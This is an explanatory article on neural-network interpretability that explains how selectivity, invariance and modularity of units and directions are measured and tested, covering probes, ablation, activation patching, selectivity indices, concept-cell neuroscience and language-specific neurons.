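# Selectivity, invariance and modularity in neural networks: what each claim means and how it is tested

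## Components of a neural network and the ways they are examined

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. During training, an optimisation procedure changes those constants a little at a time until the network produces the right outputs on a collection of examples. Nobody specifies what the intermediate steps should compute, so researchers have to find out empirically. The field that does this is called interpretability. Much of its literature consists of claims about parts of networks, for example that one part detects faces, that another ignores lighting, or that several together do arithmetic.

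A well-known example comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who describe one unit of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, as a pose-invariant dog head detector. The label makes two claims, and readers easily add a third:

- Selectivity: the unit responds more strongly to dog heads than to other things.
- Invariance: the unit's response stays the same when a nuisance variable changes, meaning a property of the input that should not matter, such as the pose of the head.
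- Modularity: the unit, alone or with the units that feed it, recognises dogs with some independence from the rest of the network.

Selectivity, invariance and modularity do not always occur together. A unit that responds only to dogs facing left is selective for dogs but not invariant to pose. A unit whose output is always zero is invariant to pose and to every other change in the input, but it is selective for nothing. A unit could also be both selective for dogs and invariant to pose in a network that has no dog module and processes dogs, cats and cars with the same components.

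### Layers, units, activations and weights

A network calculates in stages, its layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and a unit (an artificial neuron) produces one entry of that new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. With the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the result is

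a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The number a is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations differ from input to input, so any statement about what a unit responds to is a statement about some set of inputs.

The activations of a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Several of the things that researchers call components are directions in this space rather than individual units.

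### Attention heads, subspaces, SAE features and sets of weights

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. In every layer, a block of ordinary units and a set of attention heads add to that vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to the others and then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. A head's output is a vector, so it doesn't provide a single number to compare between dogs and cats. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of component types, adds that heads almost always have more than one role, which their activations alone do not reveal.

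A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, αa₁ + βa₂ + …, and a subspace is the set of points that one or more directions span. A single unit is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. Whether single units deserve special attention depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the unit axes a privileged basis when some operation, such as ReLU, acts on each axis separately. No operation does this in the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a network that computes the same function with different coordinates. There is therefore no more reason to ask what the 317th coordinate of the residual stream detects than to ask about any other direction.

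Even where the axes are special, many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This works when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic units can also arise without it.

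Researchers usually look for features on oblique directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector h as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Each dictionary direction is called an SAE feature. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards, by hand or with another model, what each feature responds to. The dictionary is not part of the original network, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of its entries may have no causal role.

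The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability papers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as having fur, and for the part of the network that represents the property. It is safer to use "feature" alone for the property and "SAE feature" for the direction.

The last kind of component is a set of weights. Neurons, heads and layers do not always correspond to individual computations, so in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each built from two directions, v and u. Each piece measures how much of v is present in the incoming activations and adds a corresponding amount of u to the outgoing ones, which is why *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes it as a read-write mechanism.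 An optimisation procedure chooses the pieces so that each input needs as few as possible and removing any combination of the others leaves the output about the same. A piece can span several attention heads, which a list of heads would not show.

### Recording responses

The oldest way to examine a component, which comes from neuroscience, is to present inputs and record the activations. A researcher can search a large dataset for the inputs that produce the strongest responses, or construct inputs that differ in only one property. For the dog head unit, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles. Constructed inputs matter most for testing invariance, because photographs that differ in pose usually differ in many other ways too.

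Recordings show which of the tested inputs drive a component. Because the researcher sets the input, the finding can be causal, but it covers only how the input affects the component, not how the component affects the output. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that neuroscientists ran into the same limit, because activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes.

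### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model contains information about the input's language. A researcher runs English and French sentences through the model, saves the layer's activations, labels them by language, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then predicts the language of new sentences well, the language is decodable from that layer. Most probes are linear, meaning they look for a direction along which the two classes separate.

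The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) writes a network's activations at layer l as f_l(x) and defines a probe as a function from f_l(x) to a property z. This function does not involve the network's own output, so a probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two units, one tracking whether a dog is present and the other tracking brightness, and every later weight on the brightness unit is zero. A probe would read brightness perfectly, but scrambling the brightness unit would not change the network's output.

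A probe can be accurate even when the activations don't represent the property it was trained to predict. Barez and colleagues describe probes that rely on a correlated property (word frequency, for example, predicts part of speech fairly well) and probes flexible enough to fit noise. A common check is the control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same probe again. The gap between the accuracy on real labels and on random ones measures how much the probe's success depends on the activations. The literature calls this gap the probe's "selectivity", although it is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the activations may contain it in a form too complicated for that probe.

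Testing whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes requires intervening on the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same SAE features once by how closely they align with the probe's weights and again by how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in them, and the two rankings may not agree.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it while the rest of the network runs as usual. The researcher chooses a measure of the output, such as the probability of the answer "dog", and takes the difference between its values on the normal and ablated runs. To ablate a direction instead of a unit, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along that direction. Doing this to a direction found by a probe is called amnesic probing, and it tests whether the information the probe decodes affects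 the output.

A component's value can be overwritten with zero, with its mean over a set of reference inputs, or with its value on another input from that set, which is called resampling. Zero is the simplest choice, but it has no special meaning for most components and can push the network into a state that no real input produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled option, because every inserted value occurs naturally.

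The choice of reference inputs affects what an ablation removes. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. If every reference picture contains a dog, a dog unit's mean activation still indicates a dog, so replacing the unit's activation with that mean will make the unit look unnecessary.

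If ablating a component damages an output, either that output depended on the component's normal activation or the value that replaced the activation disrupted the network. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the component plays no part in the output, because another component may already do the same work or may take it over after the ablation.

### Interchange intervention

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces a component's activation on one input (the base) with its activation on another (the source). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". If ablating a component spoils the answer, the component may carry the landmark, the fact that the text is English, or the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Inserting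 its activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the answer then moves from Rome towards Paris, then for prompts like these the component carries information about the landmark and the model uses it. Using an Italian version of the prompt as the source would test for language instead.

Ablation and interchange can give opposite results for the same component even when both are done correctly. Suppose two units each give 4 on a dog picture and 1 on a cat picture, and the network answers "dog" when their sum exceeds 3. Inserting either unit's dog value into the cat run raises the sum to 5, so the answer changes to "dog". Setting either unit to zero on the dog picture leaves a sum of 4, so the answer stays the same. Each unit is therefore sufficient to produce "dog", but neither is necessary. If the threshold is 6 instead, inserting one dog value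 no longer changes the answer, but setting one unit to zero does. The first network acts as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to distinguish what is sufficient to restore a behaviour from what is necessary to maintain it. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that when contributions add up, interchange measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, ablation measures its whole contribution on one, and neither quantity bounds the other.

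Researchers can also swap a single direction and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. This method is powerful, but the swap may act through a dormant pathway, a problem that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes, citing work by Makelov and colleagues. For example, one unit may vary with the feature but have no effect on the output, while another affects the output but never varies. Swapping along the diagonal between them changes the second unit by half of the first unit's difference. This changes the output, even though the feature does not affect it on ordinary inputs.

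### Why the choice of component matters

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and the network gets all four cases right. To test whether either unit carries the first input, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, which differ only in that input. Swapping in the source value of a unit that carried it should turn the answer to "true". Swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and swapping h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.86. Both answers are still "false", so neither unit in the layer passes the test.

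The coefficients, though, are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the layer is the input space rotated by that angle. Along the direction 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁. Swapping the value along that direction instead changes the two units to 0.60 and 1.28, the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.08, and the answer is "true". The claim is therefore true of a subspace of the layer, although it is false of the layer's units.

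Failing to find a property in individual units therefore does not show that the layer lacks it. Positive results for subspaces also need caution, because a layer has a finite number of units but infinitely many directions, and a search through that many candidates may find one that passes by chance. A success is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and co-workers that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any chosen algorithm. Rotations are far more restricted than such mappings, but a claim about a learned subspace still needs a test on inputs not used in the search. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a useful baseline.

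## Selectivity and how it is measured

Selectivity is the degree to which a component responds more to one feature or class of input than to others. To measure it, a researcher has to choose the test inputs and the alternatives. A unit that fires for every dog and for no vehicle is selective for dogs over cars and lorries, but it may not be selective for dogs over wolves and foxes. A complete claim therefore includes both the alternatives and the test inputs, for example "selective for dogs over these nine other classes, on these 1,000 photographs".

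*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports that 45% of the neurons it recorded in the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, were selective. A neuron counted as selective if it responded significantly more to one image than to the other images in the experiment. Such a neuron can still respond to hundreds of things the experiment didn't include.

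Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (University of Bristol, 2021), distinguishes three things a unit can be selective for. His example is a network that sorts 30 pictures into cats, dogs and mice. A unit that fires for one cat picture is selective for an item. A unit that fires for all the cats and little else is selective for a class. A unit that fires whenever a collar is visible, whether on a cat or a dog, is selective for a feature. Selectivity for a class is the easiest to test, because the list of classes is complete and each picture belongs to exactly one. Nobody has a complete list of features, so a unit that scores low for every class may still be highly selective for a feature no one has labelled.

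A probe's "selectivity" is how much more accurate the probe is on the real task than on a control task. Unlike the selectivity of a single unit, it describes a whole layer, so it can be high even if no unit in the layer prefers any class.

### The main measures

The class selectivity index compares average responses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. For each unit, the researcher calculates the mean activation for every class, takes the highest (μ_max), and compares it with the mean over the other classes (μ_rest):

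index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if all the class means are equal and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. A value of 0.5 means that the unit responds three times as strongly, on average, to its preferred class as to the rest. A convolutional network applies each unit at many positions in an image, so researchers average the unit's activation over all positions before computing the index, as *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) describes. A strong response at one position can then count the same as a weak response everywhere.

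Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit carrying a little information about every class would get a low index. The formula also requires non-negative activations. A ReLU guarantees this, but activations in a language model's residual stream can be negative, so the two means can cancel and make the denominator zero.

Precision measures selectivity using only a unit's strongest responses. The researcher ranks all the images by activation, takes the top n, and finds the share that belongs to the most common class among them. If 50 of a unit's top 60 images show lamps, its precision for lamps is 0.83.

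The area under the ROC curve is computed from all of a unit's responses. Suppose a researcher counts the unit as detecting a dog whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of dog pictures that produce a detection, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures that do. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A related measure, maximum informedness, is the largest value of sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

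Neuroscientists studying concept neurons, which respond to a particular person or object across different pictures and even to its written name, often use a z-score. The version in Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, is

SI_i = (N_i − mean of the other N_j) / (standard deviation of the other N_j)

where N_i is the average number of spikes that picture i evokes. The score measures how far one picture stands out from the variation among the rest. This makes it very sensitive to a second preferred picture. With twelve pictures, a neuron that fires equally for two of them and stays at a constant low rate for the other ten scores only about 3, however strongly it fires, because the second picture inflates the standard deviation.

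Besides computing the index, Niediek and colleagues test whether the neuron's firing rose above its level just before the picture appeared, and they require stronger evidence of a rise when the index is low. For example, they accept an index of 5 with little further evidence, but accept an index of 1 only if the corrected p-value for the rise is below 0.001.

### Ten classes of 100 images

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Take ten classes of 100 images each, one of them dogs, and two units:

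- Unit A gives 1.0 on every dog and 0.2 on everything else.
- Unit B gives 1.0 on 10 of the 100 dogs and 0 on everything else, including the other 90 dogs.

Unit A separates dogs from other things perfectly, and unit B misses nine dogs out of ten. Their scores are:

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Precision among the top 10 images | 1.0 | 1.0 |
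| Precision among the top 100 images | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Maximum informedness | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity at the best threshold | 100% | 10% |

The class index ranks unit B above unit A, although unit B is the worse dog detector. Unit A's mean is 1.0 for dogs and 0.2 for everything else, so its index is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Unit B's mean is 0.1 for dogs and zero for everything else, so its index is 0.1/0.1, or 1.0, and would be the same if the unit fired for only a single dog.

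By contrast, the 90 missed dogs lower the ROC area. Unit B has a 10% chance of responding to a random dog picture, which then outranks any non-dog picture. Otherwise both pictures score zero and the tie counts as half, so the area is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Precision depends on how far down the ranking the researcher looks. The top 10 images for unit B are all dogs, but the top 100 includes 90 images tied at zero, and about 8 of those will be dogs by chance.

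Unit A's lower index comes entirely from its resting level of 0.2. If we subtracted 0.2 from all its activations and adjusted the constants in the next layer to compensate, the network would compute the same function, but the index would rise to 1.0. The ROC area would not change, because it depends only on the order of the activations.

The z-score is undefined for both units because the other nine class means do not vary. Another index from neuroscience, d′, does give unit B a low score. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* uses d′ as its category selectivity index, defined as the difference between the mean responses to the most and least preferred categories, divided by a pooled standard deviation. Unit B's responses to dogs vary so much that its d′ is only 0.47. But d′ ignores every category between these two, so a unit that fired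 for nine classes and not for the tenth could score as high as one that fired only for dogs.

### How much the measures differ on real units

Trained networks contain units similar to Unit B. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared selectivity measures on 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

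In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. Gale and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image from outside the class. The highest score was 8%, for a unit that responded most strongly to monarch butterflies. That unit had a class index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97.

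Another monarch unit shows how the high scores arise. Of its top 60 images, 59 are monarchs, which puts it well above the 0.75 precision that earlier work required to call a unit an object detector. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the data. The rest are spread over the unit's whole activation range, including 72 with an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs, but also many more images of other things. At the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), almost all the images that activate the unit are not monarchs.

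The unit can have an informedness of 0.82 even though nearly all the images above its threshold are not monarchs, because monarchs are rare. There are about 580 other images for each monarch, so a threshold that caught every monarch and only 5% of the other images would have an informedness of 0.95 but produce about 29 false alarms per monarch. The ROC area can mislead in the same way, because it also uses rates within each group. Anyone using these measures for a rare class should also report precision at the chosen threshold.

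Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This conclusion depends on what counts as a detector, which they acknowledge is partly a matter of terminology. A unit with the 5% false-alarm rate above would be useless for detecting monarch butterflies on its own, but it would still provide good evidence to a later layer that combines thousands of units, because its firing would multiply the odds of a monarch by 20. Their results count more strongly against treating a high class index or high precision as a sign that a unit detects most members of a class and few other things.

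The class a unit prefers can also depend on the measure. Gale and colleagues generated images to activate one AlexNet unit as strongly as possible, and the people who viewed them saw dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

Martin found similar disagreements in much smaller networks. He successfully trained 78 of them to identify iris species from four measurements, read handwritten digits, or recognise types of clothing, which gave him 9,547 units to score. One unit in a digit network responded to a single image in the test set. Its class index and precision were both 1.0, but its informedness was below 0.01. This matters because many units rarely fire; a fifth of the units gave zero on more than 90% of the images.

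The choice of measure can also change which networks appear more selective. Units in the iris networks were much more selective than those in the digit networks by precision (0.98 against 0.78) and informedness (0.96 against 0.68), but slightly less selective by the class index (0.76 against 0.81). Some trends held on every measure. For example, in networks with four hidden layers, the last layer was more selective than the first.

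Counts of "detectors" are even less stable. In the clothing networks, 32% of units passed the 0.75 precision standard, but only 6 of the 1,824 units had any threshold that completely separated one class from the rest. Martin found no gap in the distribution of scores that would justify a particular cut-off. He also notes that one research group used cut-offs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same measure in three different papers.

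As researchers normally use them, all these scores measure whether a class produces unusually high activation. One of Martin's units gave 0 on every image of one clothing class and 1.0 on every other image. Its activation identifies that class perfectly, but its ordinary class index is 0.07. Reversing the comparison gives an index of 1.0.

Martin recommends maximum informedness as the most reliable of the four measures he tested, mainly because it does not inflate the scores of units that rarely fire. However, it cannot rank units that separate a class completely, because they all score 1.0 no matter how wide the gap is between that class's activations and the rest. Plotting a unit's activations for each class avoids most of these problems, and both studies use such plots to check what the scores mean.

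### Preferred inputs that nobody tested

Even a perfect selectivity score covers only the inputs tested. If a neuron fires for one picture out of 100, it might be specific to that picture's subject, or it might respond to 1% of all subjects, which would also produce about one response in 100 pictures. The 99 silent trials do little to separate these possibilities, because a neuron that responds to 1% of subjects has a 37% chance of staying silent on 99 random pictures (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37). Even at 3%, the chance is about 5%. For someone who can recognise 10,000 objects, a 3% response rate would mean the neuron responds to 300 of them.

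This problem became important in neuroscience when recordings from epilepsy patients revealed neurons that responded to different pictures of one celebrity but not to about 100 pictures of other people and things. These neurons seemed to be "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each represent a single person or object. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many things such a neuron would respond to if one could test them all.

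They let a be the fraction of all stimuli that activate a neuron and began by treating every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to k out of n pictures, the probability of that result is proportional to aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability distribution over a. They extended the method to whole recording sessions so that the many neurons that responded to no pictures also counted as evidence.

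From recordings of 1,425 units in 11 patients, the fraction of objects that a neuron responds to, *a*, was estimated to lie most likely between 0.2% and 1%. A stricter criterion for a response gave a mean estimate of 0.54%. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so a typical neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. This is highly selective, but far more than the single object that a grandmother cell would respond to.

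The calculation assumes that all the neurons have the same value of a, but one of the study's checks suggests that they do not. The model predicted about 16 responsive neurons in an average session, but the patients' recordings contained about 8. About as many pictures evoked a response as expected, so the responses must have been concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicted.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that a model in which every cell responds to the same share of stimuli fitted later recordings very badly. A model with two groups fitted the hippocampal data well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and 93% responding to only 0.1%. On the same assumption about recognisable objects, a cell in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 objects and a cell in the large group to 10 to 30. About nine in ten of the quieter cells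 would not respond to anything in a set of 100 pictures, so the neurons that researchers notice and report over-represent the busier group.

All these figures are rough. The pictures were not a random sample of what the patients knew, because experimenters favour celebrities, landmarks and relatives, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as an upper bound. On the other hand, some of the silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the silent neurons raised the mean estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%.

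The more recent recordings by Niediek and colleagues have the same limitation. Of the 339 units that responded to any picture in their final tests, only 25 responded to more than one. But each patient saw at most twelve pictures, so even a neuron with hundreds of preferred subjects could easily have responded to just one. Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive units might also have proved selective if the pictures had included the right concept.

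Selectivity is much easier to measure in artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs. But the set of alternatives is still finite. Testing a unit on photographs from AlexNet's 1,000 classes does not show how it responds to X-rays or handwriting if the photographs include neither.

### Features that occur together

A larger test set does not help when the preferred feature and the labelled class usually appear together. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 90 of the 100 dogs might wear collars, along with 45 of the 900 other subjects. A unit that gives 1 for photographs with a collar and 0 for the rest would then have a class index for dogs of 0.89 and an ROC area of 0.93. Its class index would be higher than that of unit A, the perfect dog detector. Ten times as many photographs from the same source would give the same scores, because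 most dogs and few other subjects would still wear collars.

Inputs that break the correlation between dogs and collars help show which one a unit responds to. A collar unit should fire for cats with collars but not for dogs without them, and a dog unit should do the opposite. But the researcher has to suspect collars first. If the real cause is a texture or a type of background with no obvious name, researchers may never think of the right comparison.

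Gale and colleagues suggest that their monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch pictures than in other pictures. This would explain why it does not respond at all to some monarchs and fires for many other things. The unit might be a very good detector of that feature.

A neuron in the brain can respond to two stimuli that are related in meaning but look nothing alike. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review, describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and also to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. Had the experimenters shown only celebrities, the neuron would have seemed selective for Nielsen, and more photographs of him in different clothes and settings would have supported that conclusion. According to the review, pairing a picture that activates a neuron with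 one that does not can make the neuron fire for both within hours, so its selectivity may depend on when the experimenters test it as well as on what they show.

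## Whether selective units matter to what the network does

When a unit responds selectively to dogs, it is tempting to infer that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs. Even if the selectivity measurement is sound, this inference depends on four further assumptions, and any of them can be false:

- The unit affects the output. It has no effect if all its outgoing weights are zero, and even non-zero weights don't guarantee one. If the unit adds equal amounts to two later units, and the answer depends only on the difference between those two, its contribution cancels out.
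- The effect favours the class. A unit that fires for dogs could lower the score for "dog". *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most strongly activating features have an inhibitory effect.
- The output would be different without the unit. Other units may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the same distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.
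- The effect is mainly on that class. A unit that fires only for dogs might help the network rule out cars, lorries and boats, and contribute little to telling dogs from wolves.

Recording more responses cannot settle any of these points, so most of the evidence comes from ablating selective units or training networks to have fewer of them.

### Ablating selective units in image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set one unit at a time to zero, measured the rise in the network's loss on test images, and compared it with the unit's class selectivity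 index.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth could explain part of this negative correlation, because later layers are more selective and ablations in early layers do more damage, so Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. The early layers accounted for most of the correlation, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective units also did no more damage than ablating other units.

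Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance to the network and might even be harmful. They tested only selectivity for whole classes and note that the result may not extend to units selective for a feature, such as fur or wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides losses on individual ones. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on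 at least one class by more than 10 points.

Some of these losses could be due to chance, because each class has only 200 test images and the largest of 365 losses will look large even if the ablation affects no class in particular. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and ablated the resulting directions instead of units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they ablated real units, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

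The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall damage from ablating it, but ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. That class is not always the one the unit prefers. They trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class its ablation would hurt most. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for only 38% of the units, though this is far above chance.

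The bed unit suggests one reason. The network has no "bed" class, so a unit that detects beds can contribute to several classes of room. Calling it a bedroom unit or a youth hostel unit would miss that both kinds of room contain beds.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, at each step taking the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing ten units this way cut accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Accuracy on a class can therefore depend heavily on a few units. The experiment does not show that those units are the selective ones, because Zhou and colleagues chose them by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

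How much a single unit matters also depends on the training method. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the worst-class losses in that layer. A network trained with units missing learns to spread information across its units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that different units stored some of the same features, and that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

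### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit it was trained with. It does not show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a classification loss, and they added a second term:

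loss = classification loss − α × S

S is the network's mean class selectivity, which is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then across all layers except the output layer. The index changes smoothly with the weights, so training can raise or lower it. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. The ablation studies did not manipulate selectivity, so anything that tends to accompany it, such as a unit's depth, could explain its relationship with damage. Here the researchers chose α and kept the rest of the training the same, with 20 networks for each setting, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the added term.

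On Tiny ImageNet, networks trained normally had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with normal training, and it fell below that only when selectivity dropped under about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Raising selectivity was much more harmful. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest increase they tried lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

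A network could satisfy the penalty without really becoming less selective, either by adding a constant to every activation, which lowers the index, or by moving the selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that ignores constant shifts and rotations. The low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had changed the activations by more than a shift or rotation.

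They also searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. These layers may have kept class selectivity in combinations of units, even though individual units had lost much of it.

The experiment cannot show whether any particular unit matters, because the added term acts on the whole network. A network trained without a dog unit may learn to recognise dogs in some other way, even if an ordinary network uses its dog unit to do so.

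The effect of the penalty also depends on when it starts. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, ran a similar experiment on a larger network trained on the full ImageNet. Penalising selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start reduced accuracy significantly, but introducing the penalty after five passes through the training data had little effect. Without the penalty, selectivity in these layers rose sharply during the first few passes and then fell.

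In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and intermediate layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the earlier layers as vestigial, meaning left over from a stage of training when they were useful. If so, a unit can be selective because it once helped the network learn, even though the trained network hardly needs it.

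### Language-specific neurons

The same inference appears in research on how language models handle several languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which picks out units by how often they activate. For each unit, the researcher finds the share of tokens in each language that give an activation above zero, then rescales these shares so that they add up to 1. If pₖ is the rescaled share for language k, the score is

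LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

With seven languages, the score is 0 for a unit that activates in only one and about 1.95 for a unit that activates equally often in all seven. Tang and colleagues selected the lowest-scoring 1% of units, excluding those that rarely activate in any language.

After measuring selectivity with LAPE, Tang and colleagues set each language's units to zero in several models, including LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. This made the models worse at predicting text, mainly in the language whose units were removed. They also had GPT-4 mark the answers of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 out of 10. Removing the Chinese units lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random units lowered it only to 4.18.

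The effects were less specific for other languages. Removing the Vietnamese units lowered the model's score by 0.96 points in Vietnamese and 1.02 in Spanish. These units clearly affect the model's performance, but the scores are little evidence that they are specific to Vietnamese.

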